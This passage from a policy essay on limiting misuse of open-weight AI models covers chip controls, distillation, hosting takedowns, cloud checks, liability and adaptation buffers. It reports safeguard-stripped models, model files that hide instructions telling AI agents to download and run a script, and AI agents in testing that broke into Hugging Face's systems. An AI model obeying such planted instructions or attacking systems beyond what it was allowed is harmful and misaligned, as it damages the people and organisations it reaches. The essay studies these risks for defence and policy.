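years. If $f$ is 3, halving a developer's computing delays it by about seven and a half months, and cutting it to a tenth delays it by a little over two years. If $f$ is 6, the delays are about four and a half months and 15 months. Chip controls therefore buy less time when training methods improve quickly. They also do nothing to stop someone from stripping a finished model.

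Export controls on chips reduce American chipmakers' sales and give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Smuggling, which Amodei describes as rampant, also weakens the controls. Just Security published an argument that such controls can impose delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases and fine-tuning communities have spread innovation around the world. This is a bigger problem for Amodei's main goal of keeping authoritarian states from overtaking the US than for limiting misuse, where a delay is worth having if defenders use it.

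Chip controls may also encourage open release. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a shortage of chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve their users while training the next model. A company short of chips can publish the weights and let others supply the computers to run the model. The new rule could therefore reduce the number of powerful Chinese models but give their developers more reason to release the weights.

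### Acting against distillation

Because distillation saves computing power, it could partly defeat the chip controls. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. The measured gaps are consistent with this, but they don't show how much of the progress came from distillation rather than the Chinese developers' own research.

Closed-model companies can look for customers who seem to be collecting answers for training, and Anthropic's June proposal would create channels for them to report such cases to the government and to one another. These customers are hard to detect because they can spread their questions over many accounts. At $20 per million word fragments, a developer would pay $20,000 for a million answers of 1,000 fragments each. If it used 1,000 accounts for 50 days, each account would ask only 20 questions a day. To catch this,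 a company would have to check customers' identities more strictly, which would also burden honest customers.

The government can punish unlawful distillation that companies detect. Axios reports that the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of stealing American research through distillation. The open letter warns against going too far, because developers routinely use distillation to improve and evaluate their own models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this defence of distillation the only surprising part of the letter. The letter also accepts "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, which Amodei says he wants too. The disagreement is likely to return when someone has to define which uses are unlawful.

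Restrictions on distillation would again only delay misuse. They might leave the next open-weight model less capable, but they would not make its refusals any harder to remove. They also can't stop anyone from distilling a model whose weights are already public, since no company sees the requests.

### From the Seoul commitments to the Manchester Compact

Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, summed up the case for a common standard in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026): "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." 16 companies tried to set one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 by signing the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to publish, by the next summit in February 2025, the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below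 that level.

The signatories included Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from either company, and Z.ai had gone on releasing models. Several companies that did publish frameworks have since weakened their promises to pause. The Seoul text included no inspections or penalties, so a company that ignored it lost only some reputation. The text did lead some developers to write frameworks that outsiders can now compare and criticise.

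Governments can do more than voluntary pledges can. Hall reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to discuss AI safety when they met in the US in September 2026, after an earlier meeting in Beijing in May. Britain was still seeking agreement on a basic principle on November 30, when its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would always keep control of AI. The plan, which the UK Prime Minister's Office describes in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain will pursue it while it chairs the G20 in 2027.

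The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the US and China belong to it. Of the four topics, independent checks matter most for open weights. These checks would do little good if they covered only untampered models, and a text that every G20 member can accept may well omit a requirement to test tampered ones.

### What would make a less careful developer join?

A company has a financial reason to accept a standard if

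$$pM > c,$$

where $c$ is the yearly cost of complying, $M$ is the yearly profit it makes in the countries that enforce the standard, and $p$ is the chance of losing that profit by staying out. If compliance costs $20 million and the profit is $100 million, the company should join once it thinks the chance is above 20%. If it earns nothing in those countries, no threat to shut it out will work.

Companies that give weights away often earn money abroad. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving away the weights and selling the services around them. The governments of a group of large markets could make testing models before release a condition of selling cloud services or support there. A voluntary American review lacks that leverage. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the review relies on companies wanting to stay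 in the US government's "good graces", and a source familiar with the discussions said that China doesn't care about that.

The Chinese government could also order its companies to comply. Webster has no doubt that it can stop them from publishing weights, and concludes that officials did not consider GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases have won Chinese companies users, investment and prestige around the world. In his July speech, Xi encouraged openness but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

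He doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, since the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach many people. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it. Chinese hospitals and banks run vulnerable software too, and criminals can use a downloaded Chinese model against them as easily as against anyone else. This puts Beijing, but not the company that published the model, in the position of Hirshleifer's islanders.

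Agreements between rivals often fail because neither side can check what the other is doing. Open weights make part of that checking unusually easy. If China certified that a model had passed a tampering test, American and British testers could download the model on the day of release and repeat the test. They would be too late to stop that model, but they would expose a false certificate within weeks, and other countries could refuse to trust China's next one. Nobody can check a closed model this way without its developer's help.

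Amodei thinks limited cooperation on AI and biological weapons may be possible because an epidemic would threaten China too. An agreement on biology would also be easier to write, since developers can leave much of the dangerous material out of training with little loss to ordinary customers. But it would not yet cover hacking, where the published models are already most dangerous.

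## What can be done once weights are public?

Nobody can recall a published model, but hosting sites, cloud companies and courts can still make stripped copies harder to find and riskier to use. These measures mostly affect people who act openly and have something to lose. This is a rough estimate of how much each would change what different users do:

| Measure | Casual users | Businesses | Organised criminals | States |
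|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takedowns by hosting sites | A lot | Somewhat | Little | Not at all |
| Checks by cloud companies | Only for large models | A lot | Somewhat | Little |
| Liability | Little | A lot | Little | Not at all |
| Bans on Chinese models | Little | A lot | Not at all | Not at all |

Patching software and screening DNA orders hinder attackers regardless of who they are or which model they use. But some defences take much longer to build than the capability gap allows.

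### What Hugging Face removes

Many users of stripped models download ones that somebody else made, so hosting sites have some influence over who gets them. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value and said the company would step into disputes between users and uploaders only when necessary. The company's current rules are stricter about hacking. One clause, copied in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* (May 2026), bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content meant to generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the company can remove files and suspend accounts, and users can contest its decisions.

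Most of the difficulty comes from the word "designed", because a stripped model is usually a general model that no longer refuses, and the same file can write ransomware or help a hospital analyse it. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it as stripped for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same uploader still had another stripped GLM-5.3 on the site, behind a page asking users to accept conditions. In the uploader's own tests, this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders' models also stayed up, including some they openly promoted for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only that one version.

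The developer of a popular tool for stripping safeguards from models told Stokel-Walker that the process just turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but thought that offering stripped models to everyone was a different matter. Both points are reasonable, because a site that hosts a stripped model hasn't attacked anyone but has made it available to people who lack the skill to strip one easily themselves.

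GitHub, a site for sharing code, has also had to decide which projects to allow. According to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, when a project involves sexual deepfakes or extremist propaganda, GitHub considers the context, including the project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links. It is more permissive about hacking. Under its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy, GitHub allows dual-use security research and assumes good intentions. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict access, usually by requiring people to log in, and it later lifts the restriction where it can.

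Hugging Face could judge context in the same way, but uploaders will write blander descriptions if those decide the outcome. It could instead test the most capable models on its site for refusals and hacking ability, regardless of their descriptions. A copy of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed would then get more scrutiny than a stripped model small enough to run on a phone. Verified security teams could still have access. But Hugging Face would be taking on a job that most governments haven't managed to do, and uploaders could move to a site that doesn't test.

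### What mirrors do to takedowns

In 2025, payment processors pressed another model-sharing site into banning image models that imitate real people. Its users had already begun copying them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names like "Test model", so that a search for a celebrity would find nothing. A separate website identified the files. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, traced 3,820 such files to 942 Hugging Face repositories and only 424 accounts. Hugging Face had labelled fewer than 12% of the repositories as not suitable for all audiences. It relies heavily on users to report problems, and they are unlikely to report a file if they can't tell what it does.

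Researchers and journalists disagree about whether the re-uploaded models broke the rules. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) counts them as violations of Hugging Face's ban on sexual content made without consent. 404 Media points out that the policy doesn't explicitly forbid models that imitate real people, and that such a model produces sexual images only if someone asks for them. The same ambiguity arises with hacking, but the intended use is easier to guess here because most of the models depicted female celebrities and came from a site used mainly for pornography.

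Stripped language models spread in a similar way. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that other people had repackaged each stripped model an average of 2.4 times, usually compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Those copies remain available after the original is removed. But three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, so a host could do more by acting against the busiest redistributors than by removing each new original. Removing all three accounts and their files would cut the average to about 1.1 copies.

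One of the three accounts had converted more than 26,000 models, mostly ordinary ones, so banning it would inconvenience many people who had done nothing wrong. Somebody else could also take over the conversion, since much of it is automated. The counts are approximate because 10a Labs had a language model classify the repositories and no human checked its accuracy.

Hosting sites could at least work together to find exact copies of files known to be malicious. Software can compute a short fingerprint of any file, and identical files always have the same fingerprint. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) used fingerprints to follow up the discovery of five malicious repositories. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29, but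 a file with the same fingerprint as one of them was still on another site, which showed 173 downloads. A shared list of fingerprints would have let that site detect the file automatically.

However, changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and so does compressing the model. A shared list would therefore miss most of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted. (At least four of the five booby-trapped models had names promising that they were uncensored or stripped, so the people looking for such models were the likeliest victims.)

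Takedowns can still reduce casual use. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications built on stripped models began rising quickly in mid-2025, when installation became easier, and several months before a new tool made stripping much easier. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that many developers use whatever is convenient. They may not bother if they have to search obscure sites and risk downloading a trojan. Takedowns are less likely to stop a ransomware gang, which needs to find only one working copy.

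### What cloud companies can check

The largest open-weight models need hardware that few people own. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, as Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. Loading a model with $N$ weights at $b$ bytes each takes

$$M = bN$$

bytes of memory, plus some working space. At two bytes per weight, K3 needs 5.6 terabytes. Compressed to half a byte, it needs 1.4 terabytes, which is still more than the 1.13 terabytes in a server with eight H200 chips. Two such servers would cost about $770 a day at $2 per chip-hour. Plenty of criminals could pay that, but they would have to deal with a company that could ask who they are.

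How much the company can see depends on what it sells. If it runs the model and charges for answers, it can read requests, add filters and ban accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does. If it rents out bare servers, it normally sees payment details, the number of chips and the network traffic, but not the conversation. Customers such as hospitals choose bare servers partly for this privacy. For bare servers, the most practical safeguard is an identity check before renting out large ones.

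In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. The reporting requirement would not have covered someone who only ran K3 or removed its safeguards, because neither involves training a large model from scratch. Their computing use would also have looked like ordinary business use. Anthropic's 2,200 processor-hours on GLM-5.3, for example, are equivalent to running one eight-chip server for eleven and a half days.

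Automated monitoring can also flag far more honest customers than misusers, because nearly all customers are honest. Suppose 100 of a company's million customers are misusing models, and its alarm catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 misusers and about 10,000 honest customers, so fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct. The company could use these flags to decide which accounts to review, but cutting off every flagged customer would seriously harm its business.

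Organised criminals can use stolen identities or buy access from a reseller, though this costs more and carries some risk of getting caught. States have their own data centres. Customers can also go abroad, so much of the protection depends on the least careful company, as it does with the models themselves. Feng notes that Alibaba and Huawei have adapted their own chips to run K3, so a person whom an American provider turns away may find another outside American control.

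Checks by cloud companies don't affect people who run small models on their own computers. Of the repositories 10a Labs identified, 41% held models with three to eight billion weights, a size that runs on a good laptop. Image models are often small enough to run at home too. Identity checks could therefore hinder someone who wants to hack with K3 but have almost no effect on the production of abuse images, the best-documented misuse of altered models.

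### Who could be held responsible?

The person who carries out an attack is plainly responsible, but victims often can't identify the attacker, or the attacker lives abroad and has no money to pay damages. Someone who removed the model's safeguards and uploaded it could be liable for making the attack easier, but may be a hobbyist using a pseudonym. A company that sells access to such a model is a more realistic target for a lawsuit, because it has revenue and a business address.

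Hosting sites have more money, and Hugging Face should have more than most since Nvidia bought it. But American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and how far that protection extends to model weights is unsettled. In the EU, a host is exempt from liability unless it knows it is storing something illegal and fails to act quickly, so a specific complaint can matter a great deal. Hosts also have an incentive to delete anything that draws a complaint, including models that security teams use.

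The developer is best placed to prevent the harm, since it can test the model before release and decide not to publish it. A victim would probably argue that tampering was foreseeable, and a developer would find that hard to deny after several years of experiments. The developer has two good replies. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime, and the developer can argue that the attacker would otherwise have used another model. Every developer can make that second argument by pointing to the others, just as each can truthfully report that its own model adds little risk.

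New EU product liability rules apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. They cover software, and they can treat a business that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. In technically complex cases, a court may presume that a defect caused the damage if proving it would be excessively difficult for the victim. However, the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect most hobbyists. A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers has a weaker claim to this exemption. The victim still has to show that the model was defective, and a criminal's ability to retrain a model doesn't obviously make it defective.

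The hardest part is proving which model was used. Casper and colleagues list model provenance and forensics, or tracing a model's origin, among the open technical problems for open-weight models. If police seize a model whose safeguards have been removed, they may be able to identify its parent by subtracting the original weights and checking whether the difference is small. After low-rank fine-tuning, the difference would have the simple form $BA$ described at the start. But investigators usually have the malware or the damaged network, not the model file.

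This weakens the deterrent as well as the victim's case. If a developer's model contributes to harm worth $H$ and victims can prove the connection with probability $p$, the developer expects to pay only

$$L = pH.$$

If $H$ is $200 million and $p$ is 2%, the developer's expected liability is $4 million. A court would have to multiply the damages by 50 to make the developer bear the full cost, which few legal systems would allow. Fines for skipping a pre-release test avoid this problem because a regulator doesn't have to trace an attack to prove that a company skipped the test.

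### Would a ban on Chinese models help?

Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, 2026, so anyone, including people in the United States, can use, copy and change them. According to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony*, Washington was already debating whether to restrict open-weight models when news of the Hugging Face break-in complicated the issue. Supporters of a ban worried about dependence on China and the security of Chinese models, but opponents could now cite Hugging Face as a prominent American victim that had used a Chinese model to defend itself.

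According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), the agent that attacked Hugging Face carried out "tens of thousands of automated actions". Investigating them by hand would have taken a long time. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company analysed the malware with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. A ban would have removed that option without restraining the attackers, which were agents that an American developer was testing.

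In July, Amodei objected that a ban would bind lawful businesses but not criminals, and his objection applies well beyond this unusual case. American businesses could switch to Amazon's Ergo, but in December Raschka measured it as 84 days further behind the best closed models than K3.1 Pro was. A ban would give attackers who ignored it a lead of nearly three months over law-abiding businesses that rely on open-weight models.

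The risks that a model contains a backdoor or will follow instructions hidden in an email are better reasons to limit Chinese models than misuse by criminals. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their security risks would serve American interests. The three steps in the title are in a sensible order. Tests could show which models have which flaws, standards could tell a hospital or power company what to look for, and the government could reserve restrictions for places where a hidden flaw would be most dangerous, such as military networks. These steps would protect people who use the models but do very little for people whom criminals attack with them.

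Official warnings have a similar effect with fewer drawbacks. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models. A company choosing a model to read its email can use that information. But a warning that a model seldom refuses also makes that model more attractive to somebody planning a crime.

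The programmer antirez thinks the attention to releases is misplaced. In a reply to Amodei, he argues that a closed model is just a few terabytes of data, so one insider could leak it, while an open-weight model usually comes out after testing and after similar models have been available for a while. The risk of a leak is real, and no ban on Chinese models would reduce it. But Chinese companies publish strong models every few months, whereas a leak requires someone to get past a company's security. Protecting closed weights seems worth doing in addition to managing releases.

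### Adaptation buffers

If dangerous abilities are going to spread anyway, governments can use the time before they do to prepare. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It starts when people can clearly foresee that AI will have some dangerous ability, and ends when that ability is widely available. Toner wants defenders to be ready by then.

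She first distinguishes the best models at any moment from a fixed level of ability. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so governments can keep track of the few companies that do it. But reproducing a given ability gets cheaper. If it costs $100 million today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will cost about $137,000 in six years. A rule meant to keep that ability from terrorists would have to cover a few companies at first, then thousands, and eventually anyone with a good computer. Identity checks at cloud companies would also work only for a limited time.

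Nuclear weapons are a misleading precedent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that limiting their spread took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that the limits were enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Copying a file requires no comparable material. Toner therefore doesn't want to prevent the spread of dangerous abilities indefinitely, though she supports modest efforts to delay it.

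A small formula shows what a buffer is worth. If people foresee an ability at time $F$, it becomes widely available at time $A$, and defenders need time $D$ to prepare, then society is exposed for

$$E = \max\big(0,\; D-(A-F)\big).$$

If a hospital network needs 18 months to prepare for an attack and is warned five months before an open-weight model can carry it out, the network is exposed for 13 months. Better forecasting that gives the warning six months earlier would cut the exposure to seven months. Delaying the model's release by six months would have the same effect, but better forecasting doesn't require any Chinese company's agreement.

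### Is there enough time to patch?

In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint call to action. Uren takes it as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict powerful hacking tools to well-intentioned people. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, experts told Axios that easily jailbroken open models would be able to do the same within months (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026).

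A few months is long enough for some organisations to patch their systems. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines are fixed each month, only about 3% are still vulnerable after five months. If halving the number takes six months instead, 56% are still vulnerable at that point. Browsers are closer to the first case because they update themselves, while hospital scanners and factory controllers are closer to the second because the owner may have to take them out of service to update them. Isolating such equipment from the internet or planning how to work without it may be more realistic than patching it in time.

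Defenders also need access to strong models during the buffer. Early-access programmes favour organisations that a developer already considers important, and Hugging Face fitted none of the eligible categories when OpenAI's agents attacked it. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* reports that OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into its programme, but points out that nobody can identify the next target in advance. antirez similarly complains that, without access, volunteers who maintain open-source software can't find all the flaws that a well-funded attacker could find by training an open-weight model for the job.

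Wider early access would help both groups, but every additional user makes misuse or a leak more likely. As a compromise, a developer can scan widely used software itself and send the results to the maintainers, as Z.ai offered to do with GLM-5.3. The maintainers then benefit without having access to the model, though they still need enough people to fix the problems it finds.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a broader case for resilience, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines as the capacity to adapt. They see AI as a transformative technology whose effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what models can do. They favour a wide range of defences, including reformed institutions, and call resilience the most neglected part. They founded a research organisation to study what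 slows AI's effects.

Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on how slowly institutions change partly supports the case for resilience, since criminals also have to learn new tools and most haven't reorganised their work around AI. But if the speed of adaptation depends on organisational change, small gangs may well adapt faster than hospitals, as SaferAI's Papadatos warned. That makes early preparation more important, but it also means defenders could achieve little in a buffer of a few months. Kapoor and colleagues want a portfolio of defences rather than resilience alone, which leaves room for measures that delay the spread.

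### Harms that defenders can't meet in time

For some harms, there is no buffer period in which to prepare defenses. Image models that produce sexual abuse material are already on people's own computers, and victims can't install a patch to protect themselves. Police can prosecute offenders and websites can remove the images, but only after the victim has been harmed. Taking down these models is more useful than taking down hacking tools, even though mirrors weaken the effect, because each copy that people can't find may spare someone.

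The buffer is longer in biology, but defences take much longer to build. Toner suggests universal flu vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and the ability to scale up vaccine production quickly, several of which would take years. Screening DNA orders can be set up faster. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. This works whether the customer got the sequence from a model stripped of its safeguards, a closed model or a textbook. But a determined buyer will look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

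Toner acknowledges limits to her approach. A new technique could make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end a buffer without warning. Several threats could also arrive at once. She doesn't offer the approach as a defence against AI systems that escape human control. She also says she isn't an expert in security or biology, and that her lists of defences are illustrations, not recommendations.

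In 2025, she judged that the buffer for one biological danger had already begun, because companies' own tests indicated that models would soon help novices create known pathogens. The screening rules she cited as an example came from an executive order by President Biden. President Trump had revoked that order in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the rules.
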